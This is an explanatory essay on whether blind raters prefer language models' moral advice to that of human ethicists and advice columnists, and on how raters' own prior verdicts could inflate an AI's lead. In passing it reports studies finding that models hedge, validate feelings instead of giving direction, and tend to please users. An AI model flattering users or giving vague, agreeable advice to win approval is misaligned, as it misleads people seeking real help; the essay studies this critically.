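# Does AI moral advice still beat human ethicists once raters' own verdicts are controlled for?

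## The claim and the role of the rater's own verdict

People can ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, for advice on moral questions, such as whether to report a friend's cheating. Since 2023, researchers have tested how people rate this advice, usually by showing it alongside a human's advice without saying which is which.

These experiments have led to the claim that blind raters score a language model's moral advice at least as high as a human ethicist's. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result for newspaper advice columnists in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the New York University philosopher who writes the New York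 Times advice column The Ethicist. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, found that raters, including clergy and academics, gave Appiah and the older GPT-4 roughly equal ratings.

Most raters have their own view of what someone facing a dilemma should do. A rater might read a letter from an unfaithful husband, decide he should confess, and then read two replies, only one of which tells him to confess. If she scores that reply higher, it may be because the advice is better or because it matches her own view. Over many raters, a preference for matching advice could put an AI ahead of an ethicist whose advice is just as good.

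### Verdict, reasons and prose

A piece of moral advice has a verdict, reasons and prose. The *verdict* is the adviser's view of what is right or should be done in the dilemma. The reasons are the considerations the adviser gives for that verdict, and the prose is the wording, tone, order and length. Raters see all three at once and usually give them a single score.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short moral explanations, with one in each pair written by an undergraduate and the other by GPT-4. In one scenario, a man who wants money for drugs holds a passerby at gunpoint. The student calls this wrong because the man hurt an innocent person and robbed him to feed an addiction. GPT-4's explanation gives the same verdict, but appeals to the victim's right to safety and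 personal autonomy and adds that the money will prolong a cycle of addiction and harm. A rater who prefers GPT-4's answer here cannot be doing so because she agrees with its verdict, since the student reached the same one.

Reasons and prose are harder to separate from each other. GPT-4's answers in that experiment averaged 405 characters against the students' 324, even though the researchers had asked it to be brief, and Aharoni and colleagues concede that people may use word choice to infer meaning and hence quality. A peer-reviewed reply to them states its thesis in its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. Meincke and colleagues tried to match the style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a sample, but they still list as a limitation that their raters judged the usefulness of the advice together with its writing.

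The verdict is easier to isolate because a reader can often code it as a yes or a no. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used GPT-4o for this coding. The model was given a dilemma, a piece of advice and a possible action, and judged whether the advice favoured the action, with "ambiguous" as a third option. Its labels agreed with a human's 88% of the time.

The third option matters because some advice has no verdict. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the trolley problem (should I pull a lever so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five?) to GPT-4o a thousand times. The model advised pulling the lever in 41.5% of its answers and advised against it in 30.7%. Another 26.1% avoided a clear yes or no, and the rest were refusals. For a rater who would pull the lever, only the 30.7% contradict her own verdict, so it would be a mistake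 to count the evasive answers as disagreement. The figures also show that the model's verdict on a dilemma can change from one request to the next, so an experiment that shows raters one stored answer has sampled the model only once.

### The terms

A *prior verdict* is the rater's own verdict on the dilemma, recorded before she reads any advice. Advice is a *verdict match* when it recommends the same thing as her prior verdict. A source's *match rate* is the share of rater-dilemma pairs in which its advice is a verdict match. The *match effect* is how much higher a rater scores advice because its verdict matches hers.

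*Stated agreement*, by contrast, is a rater's report, after reading the advice, that she agrees with it. Aharoni and colleagues asked for this kind of report ("Which response do you agree with more?"). A rater may choose a response because it matches what she already thought, because it made a good argument that changed her mind, or because she approves of its reasons when both responses reach the same verdict. Telling these apart requires a record of her verdict from before she read the advice.

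*Perceived quality* covers ratings such as useful, trustworthy, thoughtful or correct, as distinct from whether the advice is good. Some of these ratings probably depend more than others on whether the rater agrees with the advice's verdict. People would find it hard to call advice correct if they thought its conclusion was wrong, but they sometimes call someone they disagree with thoughtful.

A *blind rating* is one that a rater makes without being told whether a human or an AI wrote the text, though the rater may still guess. Only seven of the 286 participants in the study by Aharoni and colleagues guessed unprompted that a machine had written some of the passages, which is reassuring. But the licensed clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* could not tell GPT-4's psychological advice from an expert's, and still gave higher ratings to whatever they believed an expert had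 written. Blinding also doesn't control for verdicts, because raters can still read the verdict in the text and agree or disagree with it.

*Partialling out* a variable means estimating the difference between two sources while holding that variable, here the verdict match, constant. Researchers usually do this with a regression model.

### The comparative Moral Turing Test

The standard behind the claim goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a machine passes a test of intelligence if a judge who questions it in writing cannot tell its answers from a person's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser applied the idea to ethics in 2000 with their Moral Turing Test. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) restates one version, in which the judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying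 details removed. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. Such a test is attractive because nobody has to settle first which ethical theory is right.

Allen, Varner and Zinser note, however, that requiring a machine to be indistinguishable from a human might set too low a standard. A machine might also fail because the judge recognises it by its better conduct. They therefore proposed a *comparative Moral Turing Test*, in which the judge compares how moral the machine and the human are instead of guessing which is which. The machine passes if she rates it at least as highly as the human.

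Aharoni and colleagues ran a modified form of both tests, and the results came apart in just the way that Allen, Varner and Zinser had worried about. GPT-4 passed the comparative test. It failed the other one, since 80.1% of participants, once they knew that a machine had written one text in each pair, picked out the machine's text more than half the time. The researchers suggest that its perceived superiority may have given it away. (Its human rivals were students, not ethicists, although the researchers had chosen the best-rated answers from a pool of 68 undergraduates.)

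The comparative test measures perceived quality, since its only evidence is the judge's report and it doesn't compare responses with a correct answer. It therefore doesn't need an agreed ethical theory, but the judge's own moral views affect the result. A judge who sees only actions, without reasons or prose, has little to go on except whether she would have approved of doing the same. One could defend relying on judges' approval as some evidence of quality if they are decent moral evaluators. Even then, a pass shows that the judges approved of the AI's conduct or advice, and showing that the AI reasons better than the human would take a further argument. Dillion and colleagues seem to have moved towards this more careful reading. Their preprint had "Outperforms Expert Ethicist" in its title, while the published version has "rivals" and "perceived moral expertise".

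### How matching could produce an advantage

Prior verdicts can lift an AI's average above an ethicist's only if two things hold. The AI must match more raters than the ethicist does, and a match must raise ratings. If raters love to hear their own opinion but both advisers supply it equally often, both averages rise together and the comparison is untouched. If the AI matches far more raters but they score advice without regard to its conclusion, again nothing happens. A formula puts the two conditions together:

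gap in mean rating = match effect × (AI match rate − human match rate) + remainder

Suppose that unmatched raters give the AI's advice an average of *u* points and the ethicist's *v* points, and that a match adds *m* points for either adviser. If the AI matches a share *a* of raters and the ethicist a share *h*, their mean ratings are *u* + *ma* and *v* + *mh*. Subtracting the ethicist's mean from the AI's gives *m*(*a* − *h*) + (*u* − *v*). The remainder, *u* − *v*, is the difference that would be left if the two advisers matched equally often. It includes the effects of smoother prose and greater length as well as better reasons, so it is not a measure of merit.

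In an invented example, advice scores 5.6 on a seven-point scale when it matches the rater's own verdict and 4.4 when it doesn't, whoever wrote it, so the match effect is 1.2. The AI matches 70% of raters and the ethicist 55%. The AI's mean is 0.70 × 5.6 + 0.30 × 4.4 = 5.24, and the ethicist's is 0.55 × 5.6 + 0.45 × 4.4 = 5.06. The AI leads by 0.18 points even though the two sets of advice are equal in quality. The formula gives the same answer, 1.2 × (0.70 − 0.55) = 0.18.

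The table shows variations on the example. "Better" means that every rater, matched or not, would score the AI's advice 0.10 points higher than the ethicist's, and "worse" means 0.10 points lower.

| Invented case | AI match rate | Ethicist match rate | AI mean | Ethicist mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches more raters, equal quality | 70% | 55% | 5.24 | 5.06 | +0.18 |
| AI matches more raters, advice worse | 70% | 55% | 5.14 | 5.06 | +0.08 |
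| AI matches fewer raters, equal quality | 40% | 55% | 4.88 | 5.06 | −0.18 |
| AI matches fewer raters, advice better | 40% | 55% | 4.98 | 5.06 | −0.08 |

In the second row an AI with worse advice passes the comparative Moral Turing Test, and in the last row an AI with better advice fails it. A gap of 0.18 on a seven-point scale is worth worrying about because the gaps in real experiments can be small too. In the pilot study by Meincke and colleagues, blind raters rated GPT-4's advice 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48.

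Correcting for whether advice matches the rater's own verdict can also favour the machine, as in the lower half of the table. In the footbridge dilemma, where stopping the trolley means pushing a man to his death, GPT-4o never advised pushing in a thousand answers, according to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, while OpenAI's o1-mini advised it in 40.1% of its answers. If most raters object to pushing, o1-mini would match fewer of them than an ethicist who also objects, and its ratings would understate the quality of its advice. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report that people distrust utilitarian moral advisers, who recommend whatever produces the most good overall. This is roughly what we would expect if raters penalise verdicts they do not share, though they may have other grounds for the distrust.

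The possible size of the difference in match rates depends on how often the two advisers disagree. When they give the same verdict, they match the same raters and the difference is zero. When they give opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no question, every rater with a prior verdict matches exactly one of them. So if they disagree on a share *d* of dilemmas, and a share *p* of raters sides with the AI on those, the difference in match rates is *d*(2*p* − 1). To get the 15 points of the invented example from advisers who disagree on 30% of dilemmas, three in four raters would have to side with the AI on those dilemmas. If the advisers disagreed on only 10% of dilemmas, the difference could not exceed 10 points. A researcher could therefore calculate the maximum difference by coding the advice, without asking raters anything, though hedged advice would make the calculation harder but still possible.

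The formula assumes that a match is worth the same to both advisers, which may well be false. An adviser who sets out the other side's case before disagreeing with it may lose fewer points with raters on that side. Suppose the AI's unmatched advice scores 4.8 instead of 4.4, and the rest of the first example stays the same. The AI's mean rises to 5.36 and the gap to 0.30. With the ethicist's match effect of 1.2, matching accounts for 0.18 of that gap and 0.12 remains. With the AI's smaller match effect of 0.8, matching accounts for 0.12 and 0.18 remains. Both splits are arithmetically correct, so anyone who reports how much of an AI's lead survives the correction also has to report whose match effect they used.

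## Blind comparisons with newspaper ethicists and advice columnists

To measure how much of an AI's lead comes from matching raters' own verdicts, researchers need each rater's verdict from before they read the advice. Neither Howe and colleagues nor Meincke and colleagues asked for it, and accounts of the experiments by Dillion and colleagues do not mention it. These experiments are still informative because the AI's lead ranges from very large to almost nothing, and some explanations fit that range better than others.

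### Ten advice columns

Howe and colleagues picked five questions at random from each of ten advice columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners, Ask a Manager and The Ethicist. In June 2023 they pasted each question into a new chat with GPT-4, asked it only to respond, and kept its first answer. They then cut any words that gave away the author, such as "I am a chatbot". They recruited 404 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read one question with the columnist's answer and GPT-4's, and chose which was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic and more helpful, and then which was better.

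GPT-4 won all five comparisons. About three-quarters of participants preferred its answers, according to Howe (2023), in *Move over, agony aunt*, a popular article about the study. GPT-4's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' averaged 142, so the researchers ran the survey again with 401 participants and told GPT-4 to stay within the columnist's word count. It won all five again. Participants could not reliably identify the computer's answer in either survey, but 77% in the first and 85% in the second said they would rather have a human answer a question of their own.

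These surveys are weaker evidence about ethicists than about advice columnists in general. Only five of the fifty questions came from The Ethicist, so about 40 people in each survey read a reply from it, and Howe and colleagues give no separate result for those replies. Some of the other columnists write to entertain. In one letter, a marine biologist in Southern California had fallen in love with a man who was moving to the Rocky Mountains, and she thought a long-distance relationship would be irrational. The columnist's reply begins "What the hell are you talking about?" and orders her to give it six months. GPT-4's reply offers sympathy, raises the possibility of a coastal town near some mountains, allows that the two careers might have to come first, and ends with the hope that whatever they choose feels right to both of them.

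A rater who thinks the couple should part disagrees with the columnist but would struggle to disagree with GPT-4. If she prefers GPT-4 for that reason, that would be a kind of matching effect. A rater who thinks they should stay together might also prefer GPT-4, because she dislikes seeing a stranger get shouted at. The survey cannot distinguish these two raters, because raters never had to say what the marine biologist should do or whether they agreed with either answer.

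### Twenty letters to The Ethicist

Meincke and colleagues used only The Ethicist, so their experiments test the claim more directly. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), a working paper on the pilot study, describes how the researchers produced the AI's answers. The 20 dilemmas came from columns published between May and August 2023, and the training data for the version of GPT-4 they used ended in September 2021, so it could not have included Appiah's replies. In the prompt, they told GPT-4 that it was an ethicist answering readers' questions and gave it a sample of Appiah's writing, a reply about parents who planned to disinherit children for marrying outside their faith. They adjusted the prompt until the answers roughly matched Appiah's in length and paragraphing (323 words on average against his 343), without judging their content, and generated one answer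 per letter.

In one of the letters, a 44-year-old man asks whether to tell his spouse about a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month, which he has hidden for their whole marriage. GPT-4 answers that secrecy erodes trust, expresses sympathy for his wish to be loved for himself, and points out that his spouse, a doctor with long hours, might have chosen to work less. It never explicitly tells him to disclose the fund, but it praises his leaning towards honesty and refers to the "inevitable conversation" ahead. A coder would have to count that as a verdict in favour of telling, so GPT-4 did take a position on at least some of these letters.

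The pilot's raters were 100 paid survey participants from Prolific, 69 MBA students at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and 17 experts from a panel of academics and clergy. Some rated single replies for usefulness from 1 to 7. Others read both replies to a letter and had to choose the more useful one. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, that the rating question began "Imagine you are the reader and you asked this question" and that raters were then asked how useful the advice would be "to you".

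That wording probably gives the rater's prior verdict more influence than a question about the quality of the reasoning would. To judge whether advice would be useful to her, a rater has to imagine what she would want to do about the trust fund. If she is sure she would never mention it, even a good argument for confessing is of little use to her.

The table combines the average ratings from the working paper with the percentages from the published one.

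| Panel | Appiah, mean usefulness | GPT-4, mean usefulness | GPT-4 chosen over Appiah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5.05 | 5.06 | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51.3% |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55.5% |

GPT-4's 0.11-point lead in the pilot is not significant. It comes from a regression that adjusts for some raters being more generous and some letters being easier to answer. The raw averages are even closer, and two of the three are slightly higher for Appiah.

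When raters had to choose, they picked GPT-4 57% of the time, a barely significant preference. Most of it came from the Prolific sample, the only panel with a significant preference of its own. The expert result deserves less weight than it usually gets, because eleven experts made only 110 choices and the 95% confidence interval for the odds of choosing GPT-4 runs from 0.51 to 3.00 (about 34% to 75%). The data are therefore compatible with experts substantially preferring either Appiah or GPT-4.

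GPT-4 tied on ratings but won on choices. This may be due to chance, since the two tasks had different raters. But when two replies were of similar quality, raters may have chosen the one that recommended what they already thought, or the one with smoother prose. Meincke and colleagues have posted their materials and raw data, so anyone could code the 40 replies, count the letters on which the two advisers disagree, and calculate the largest possible difference in how often their advice matches raters' own verdicts.

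The main study recruited another 642 people from Prolific and asked each about five of the 20 letters. One group read only the letters and said whether they would rather have advice on each from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. A second group read both replies with their sources shown and chose GPT-4's as the more useful 46.8% of the time. A third group read both replies without seeing the sources and chose GPT-4's 53.7% of the time.

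Ratings followed the same pattern. With sources shown, Appiah led by 0.28 points on the seven-point scale. When raters were blind, GPT-4 led by 0.11, which again was not significant (*p* = .082). Showing the sources therefore shifted the gap between identical texts by 0.39 points in Appiah's favor, more than three times GPT-4's blind lead.

Meincke and colleagues report two departures from their preregistered protocol. They had planned to ask which source people would prefer to follow, but they asked the second and third groups which advice was more useful. They acknowledge that this change may partly explain the rise from 27.4% to 46.8%. A programming error also removed the attention checks planned after each dilemma, leaving only one at the start, which asked participants to write the answer to 3 + 2 as a word. Inattentive raters would have added noise and probably made real differences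 look smaller. Neither problem biases the comparison between the named and blind groups, because both answered the same question under the same conditions.

The relevant figure for comparing advice is 53.7%, which puts GPT-4 and Appiah roughly level on average, but the results varied a lot between letters. The regression's estimates of this variation imply that blind raters would choose GPT-4 about 69% of the time on a letter one standard deviation more favourable to it than average, and about 39% of the time on a letter one standard deviation less favourable. We would expect variation like this if the two gave different verdicts and raters sided with GPT-4 on some letters and with Appiah on others, but also if Appiah wrote better in some weeks than in others.

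The first group could have settled some of this. These 219 people had read the letters but no advice, so the researchers could have recorded their verdicts before any advice influenced them. The researchers asked them which adviser they wanted. One more question, about what the letter-writer should do, would have given an estimate of the lay verdict on all 20 letters and of how often each adviser matched it.

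Terwiesch and Meincke noted in 2023 that averaging over raters penalises controversial advice. They wrote that it might be better to offer two replies that score 1 and 7 than one that confirms the average person's moral outlook and scores 5 out of 7, because the person asking can ignore the bad reply. They also suspected that GPT-4's good ratings came from its training, in which human feedback probably rewards agreeable answers and discourages controversial ones. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that Appiah, in emails after the study, credited the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". An adviser near the cultural average will match many raters, so this is close to the matching hypothesis. It remains a suggestion, because nobody in the study measured what the average rater thought.

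### GPT-4o against Appiah

The strongest result for the AI comes from the two experiments by Dillion and colleagues. This account of them relies on press reports about the preprint and on later papers that cite the work, so the published version may differ in detail.

In the first experiment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults rated moral explanations, some by the older model GPT-3.5-turbo and some by other participants. They rated the model's explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and they agreed with its assessments more often. The differences were small. (Meincke and colleagues, summarising the same preprint, name GPT-4o as the model that beat ordinary people, so one of the two accounts is probably mistaken about this.)

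In the second experiment, 900 raters rated advice from GPT-4o and Appiah on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist. They considered GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* also reports 900 raters and higher ratings for GPT-4o, and includes cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection to ranking crowd workers' judgment above Appiah's. Neither article gives the size of GPT-4o's lead, so it cannot be compared with the 0.11 points that Meincke and colleagues found for GPT-4.

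Raters in the first experiment stated their own agreement, so the higher agreement may reflect persuasion as well as a match with verdicts they already held. The experiment also compared the AI with ordinary participants, much like the students in the study by Aharoni and colleagues, so we couldn't draw conclusions about Appiah from even a clean measure of that match. Neither press account mentions a question about agreement in the experiment with Appiah, where it would have been most useful.

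GPT-4o led on correctness in that experiment, but The Decoder reports that raters saw no significant difference in nuance. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if raters favored advice that matched their own verdicts, since ratings of correctness should depend on the verdict much more than ratings of nuance do. The evidence is weak, though, because GPT-4o also led on thoughtfulness, which should not depend much on the verdict either. Reports of the nuance result also conflict. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a preprint, apparently the same one, in which people rated models as more nuanced than Appiah.

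Other factors could also explain GPT-4o's lead. Dillion and colleagues found that it used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which they thought might explain part of the difference. Their raters could often tell which texts came from an AI, although nobody had told them that an AI was involved. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data overlap in time with at least some of the columns, so the model may have been trained on Appiah's answers. This may have given it an unfair advantage. But if GPT-4o had copied Appiah's conclusions, both would agree with the same raters, so agreement with raters' own verdicts could not explain the lead.

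### What newer models change

OpenAI has since replaced all the models in these comparisons (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) with GPT-5 and its successors. Even the main study by Meincke and colleagues, which ran in 2025, used advice from GPT-4, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that the researchers wonder whether a new run would give different results. No blind comparison of a newspaper ethicist with a model released in 2025 or 2026 appears to exist.

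The closest experiment, *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is about self-discipline. It used 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with procrastination and bad habits. For each post, it compared the most upvoted reply, another highly rated reply, and one answer each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 blind raters, who worked as teachers, counsellors, personal trainers, recruiters and the like, rated and ranked both models above both human replies. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on almost every quality, so today's models might not beat Appiah by more than GPT-4o did.

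This experiment is also some evidence that matching isn't the whole explanation. People who write to a self-discipline forum want to be more disciplined, and hardly any rater will think they shouldn't. Raters can still disagree about methods, but much less than about whether to confess an affair. The models won anyway, so something other than the verdict must be able to give them a lead.

A follow-up with 49 raters points towards presentation. Kumar and colleagues asked a language model to improve the top Reddit replies and GPT-4o's answers with small edits, while keeping the original message. The edited human replies came first when raters ranked the advice for overall effectiveness, ahead of the edited GPT-4o answers. The edits were not all that small, since the human replies grew from 113 words on average to 317. When the researchers had the model follow human raters' suggestions instead,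 the replies stayed at about 120 words and came last. That makes length an obvious suspect, although Howe and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept its lead over the columnists at equal length. (Asked which advice would do the most good in the long run, raters put the edited GPT-4o answers first, so the order also depends on the question.)

More recent models have been tested on moral reasoning, but without readers rating their advice. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should include, and had models write checklists for the same cases. GPT-5.4's checklists covered 88% of what the philosophers had listed and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 89%, as judged by another language model. The two models' open-ended analyses of the cases met only 68% and 71% of the philosophers' criteria. These scores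 count considerations, so nobody's prior verdict directly affects them. They don't measure whether a reader of The Ethicist would prefer a model's analysis to Appiah's column.

### Advice that takes no side

The dolphin letter suggested that GPT-4 may do well by saying nothing a reader could object to. Meincke and colleagues found evidence that this can also backfire. On average, people who read both replies with the sources shown chose GPT-4 more often than people who read only the letter, but on four letters they chose it less often, by a statistically significant margin.

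The four, in order of the size of the drop, are numbers 10, 1, 7 and 3. The numbering seems to follow the list in the working paper. If so, number 10 is from the chair of a college department who wonders about using ChatGPT for administrative work. Number 1 is about beachgoers who claim a spot early with their belongings and then leave. In number 7, someone asks whether it is wrong to pay admission to a historic site owned by the Sons of Confederate Veterans. Number 3 is about a father whose stolen bicycle was returned under intimidating circumstances and who is unsure whether he paid the right reward.

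On rereading these letters, Meincke and colleagues noticed that they are less emotional than others, such as those about infidelity, and that Appiah had given clear directions on what to do while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. They offer this as a lead for future research, which seems right, because they looked for the pattern after seeing the results and found it in only four cases. The two features also occur together, so either could be responsible. A third possible explanation is that the preference for AI started higher on these letters. People may be especially willing to ask ChatGPT how it should be used, which would leave more room for their preference to drop once they saw its advice.

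Suppose, though, that vagueness really did cost GPT-4 votes on the beach letter. Could it have gained votes on others? The invented numbers from the previous section show when it would. There, advice scores 5.6 with raters whose verdict it matches and 4.4 with the rest. An ethicist who takes a side that a share *h* of raters favours averages 4.4 + 1.2*h*. Now let an equally good but noncommittal reply score *c* with everybody, since it neither matches nor contradicts anyone. The noncommittal reply wins whenever

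*h* < (*c* − 4.4) / 1.2

If *c* is 5.0, halfway between the two scores, a vague reply outscores the ethicist only when fewer than half of raters agree with him. If raters read their own opinion into the vague reply and score it 5.3, it wins unless more than three-quarters agree with the ethicist. If they find evasion irritating and score it 4.7, it wins only when fewer than a quarter agree with him. So vague advice has no general advantage. It should do well against an ethicist who takes unpopular positions and badly against one who firmly states the majority view.

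This fits the four letters if most raters shared Appiah's view of them. They may well have, since few people would strongly defend abandoned beach towels, but nobody asked them. If this explanation is right, raters should prefer GPT-4's more abstract answers only where Appiah's directions are unpopular. Researchers could easily test this by reusing the existing replies and asking new raters for their own verdicts first.

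The evidence that models tend to avoid directives is stronger than the evidence that readers reward them for it. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) compared four models' replies with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum. In the human comments, language that tells or permits the poster to act was about five times as common as language that validates feelings. In the models' replies, validating language was roughly four times as common as language that tells or permits the poster to act. Models often recognised the same problems as the commenters, but where a commenter would tell the poster to leave, a model would say that the poster deserved respect.

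The difference was largest where people agreed most. On 153 posts, at least 70% of the substantial comments contained language about leaving, typically because of abuse, infidelity or threats. The models recommended leaving about half as often as the human commenters did. By the reasoning above, these are the worst posts on which to be vague, since a commenter who says "leave" agrees with almost everybody. But van Nuenen collected no blind ratings, so we don't know how much vagueness would have lowered the models' ratings. He also acknowledges that Reddit voters favour blunt and confident comments, which makes the forum an extreme standard of directness. A philosopher with 340 words in the New York Times is probably closer to the models in directness. Van Nuenen chose the models partly for their low cost (OpenAI's was GPT-4.1-nano), and stronger models may behave differently.

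*ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark of how far models go to please their users, contains similar examples, in which a human gives direct advice and every model tested answers indirectly. But in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), where people and models tried to talk quiz-takers into particular answers, the people used hedging words about 40% more often than the models did. Models can be very emphatic when they have an answer to argue for, but they may be more cautious when they have to decide how to help a stranger with a moral problem.

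The instructions might therefore explain some of the difference between the two experiments with GPT-4. Howe and colleagues let it answer in its default style, and about three-quarters of participants preferred it. Terwiesch and Meincke first showed it a column in which Appiah takes a side, fearing that the parents' plan is neither wise nor decent, and raters then chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Perhaps the example made GPT-4 more likely to reach a verdict, and so to contradict some of its readers. But the human writers also differed, and at least one of the columnists was much ruder than Appiah, so the two percentages can't show how much the instructions mattered. A much better test would be to generate new answers to the same 20 letters, with and without the sample column, and show both sets to blind raters.

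## Comparisons that also asked raters whether they agreed

Two other studies asked raters whether they agreed with what they read. The human writers in these studies were undergraduates and paid survey participants, so the results can't show how a model compares with an ethicist such as Appiah. But they are relevant to the narrower question of whether people prefer AI-written moral judgments because of their verdicts.

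### Agreement as one quality among ten

Aharoni and colleagues asked their 286 raters ten questions about each of ten pairs of passages. The questions included which response the rater agreed with more and which responder was more virtuous, trustworthy or intelligent. Raters could pick either passage or say they had no preference. For each question, the researchers counted a choice of GPT-4's passage as −1, a choice of the student's as +1 and no preference as 0, then added up the results for the ten pairs. Scores on each question could therefore range from −10 to +10, with negative scores favouring the AI.

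| Quality | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | −2.96 | 2.63 |
| Rational | −2.40 | 2.80 |
| Agreement | −2.10 | 2.83 |
| Trustworthy | −1.54 | 2.29 |
| Virtuous | −1.17 | 2.36 |
| Fair | −1.12 | 2.50 |
| Better person | −1.08 | 2.39 |
| Compassionate | 0.01 | 2.85 |

The mean of −2.10 for agreement says that the average rater agreed more with GPT-4 in about two more pairs than she agreed more with the student. If nobody had ever chosen "no preference", that would be a split of roughly six pairs to four. Opinions varied a lot, and some raters sided with the students more often than with GPT-4. (The two remaining questions, about bias and emotion, showed no significant difference once the researchers corrected for running ten tests.)

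Intelligence and rationality both rank above agreement in the table, and raters saw no difference in compassion. This is some evidence that they were responding to more than agreement. If they had simply given high marks to whichever passage they agreed with, we might expect agreement to rank first and the other qualities to follow some way behind. The evidence isn't strong, because the students may have written with more warmth, in which case agreement with GPT-4 could have raised its compassion ratings to match theirs.

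The researchers averaged the agreement item with the other nine into one quality score, so they did not control for agreement. They had decided in advance to do this if the ten items were consistent enough with each other, and they were (Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this consistency, was 0.82 against a threshold of 0.80). To control for agreement, they would have had to treat it as a possible cause of the other nine ratings.

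Leaving the item out of the average would not fix this. Based on the reported means, the average score would move only from about −1.29 to −1.20, but this small change does not rule out an effect of agreement. A rater who called GPT-4 more trustworthy *because* she agreed with it would still contribute to the −1.20.

The researchers took the human passages from answers collected in an introductory philosophy course. Two trained raters screened the answers, which had to be at least 150 characters long, explain why the act was or wasn't wrong, and give at least one moral reason. The raters also scored each answer for overall quality and for how much they agreed with it, and the researchers used the highest-ranked ones. They used GPT-4's first answer to each question.

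So the students' passages had already been screened for agreement, unlike GPT-4's. That should have raised the students' match rate, and if so, correcting for verdict matches might even increase GPT-4's lead. How much the screening helped depends on whether two trained raters at a university think like the people who later judged the passages, a sample of American adults with an average age of 47. The two groups surely agree about the armed robbery scenario, but they may not agree about whether a man may wear a skirt to the office, another of the scenarios.

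### Acts that nearly everyone condemns

Five of the ten scenarios describe moral transgressions, including the robbery at gunpoint, hitting a pizza boy, shooting a dog and setting a fire. The other five describe breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. Aharoni and colleagues define moral transgressions as acts that violate a moral value and that people everywhere judge to be wrong. People commonly rate breaches of convention as permissible in some circumstances and not *morally* wrong.

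This lets us test the matching hypothesis without knowing any rater's prior verdict. Two writers can easily reach different verdicts on the T-shirt, and raters with views about funerals will agree with only one of them. Both writers will almost certainly call the robbery wrong. If GPT-4 led because its verdicts matched more raters, its lead should be largest on the breaches of convention, where writers can most easily disagree.

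The researchers found the opposite. They scored each kind of scenario separately on a scale from −5 to +5, and the median was −0.90 for moral transgressions and −0.40 for breaches of convention. (The article prints these as −90 and −40, which are impossible on this scale.) The same raters judged both kinds, and the difference was highly significant and of moderate size (*r* = 0.35).

When the two passages give the same verdict, each rater agrees with both or neither, so any lead GPT-4 has on that pair must come from its reasons or its prose.

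How widely this applies depends on the passages. The article's main text prints only the gunpoint pair and does not tabulate the verdicts in the other nine, which are in its supplement. The verdict is very probably the same for the other moral transgressions, unless the full scenarios contain some justification for shooting the dog. The verdicts on the breaches of convention are uncertain. Aharoni and colleagues note that GPT-4 drew the typical distinction between the two kinds of act, which suggests that it did not condemn the T-shirt in the way it condemned the robbery. Each student had to give a moral reason to pass the screening, which may have favoured students who thought there was something wrong with the T-shirt.

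Matching might have worked against GPT-4 on breaches of convention. If its advantage in reasons and prose was the same for both kinds of scenario, but its verdicts on clothes and table manners matched fewer raters than the students' did, its lead would shrink on the breaches of convention, as it did. So the contrast doesn't rule out an effect of matching on ratings. It does show that GPT-4 can lead comfortably where matching can explain almost none of the lead, which matters more for the claim that AI moral judgments only look better because people already agree with them.

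Raters might also agree about the verdict and still differ about how wrong an act is, or why. In the gunpoint pair, the student's answer says that the man "robbed a hard-working person", but the scenario doesn't establish that he got any money or that the passerby works hard. GPT-4 sticks more closely to the facts, mentioning the man's *intention* to use the stolen money for drugs. A careful rater could condemn the robbery and still agree more with GPT-4's response for that reason alone. The mean of −2.10 for agreement therefore reflects agreement with reasons as well as verdicts, probably to a large extent on the moral transgressions, so we can't read it as a difference in match rates.

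Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better on the moral transgressions because its justifications were more impartial and nuanced than the students'. That is plausible, but nobody measured either quality in the passages. With only five scenarios of each kind, a few unusually weak student answers could also have produced the difference.

### Separate questions about the verdict and the reasons

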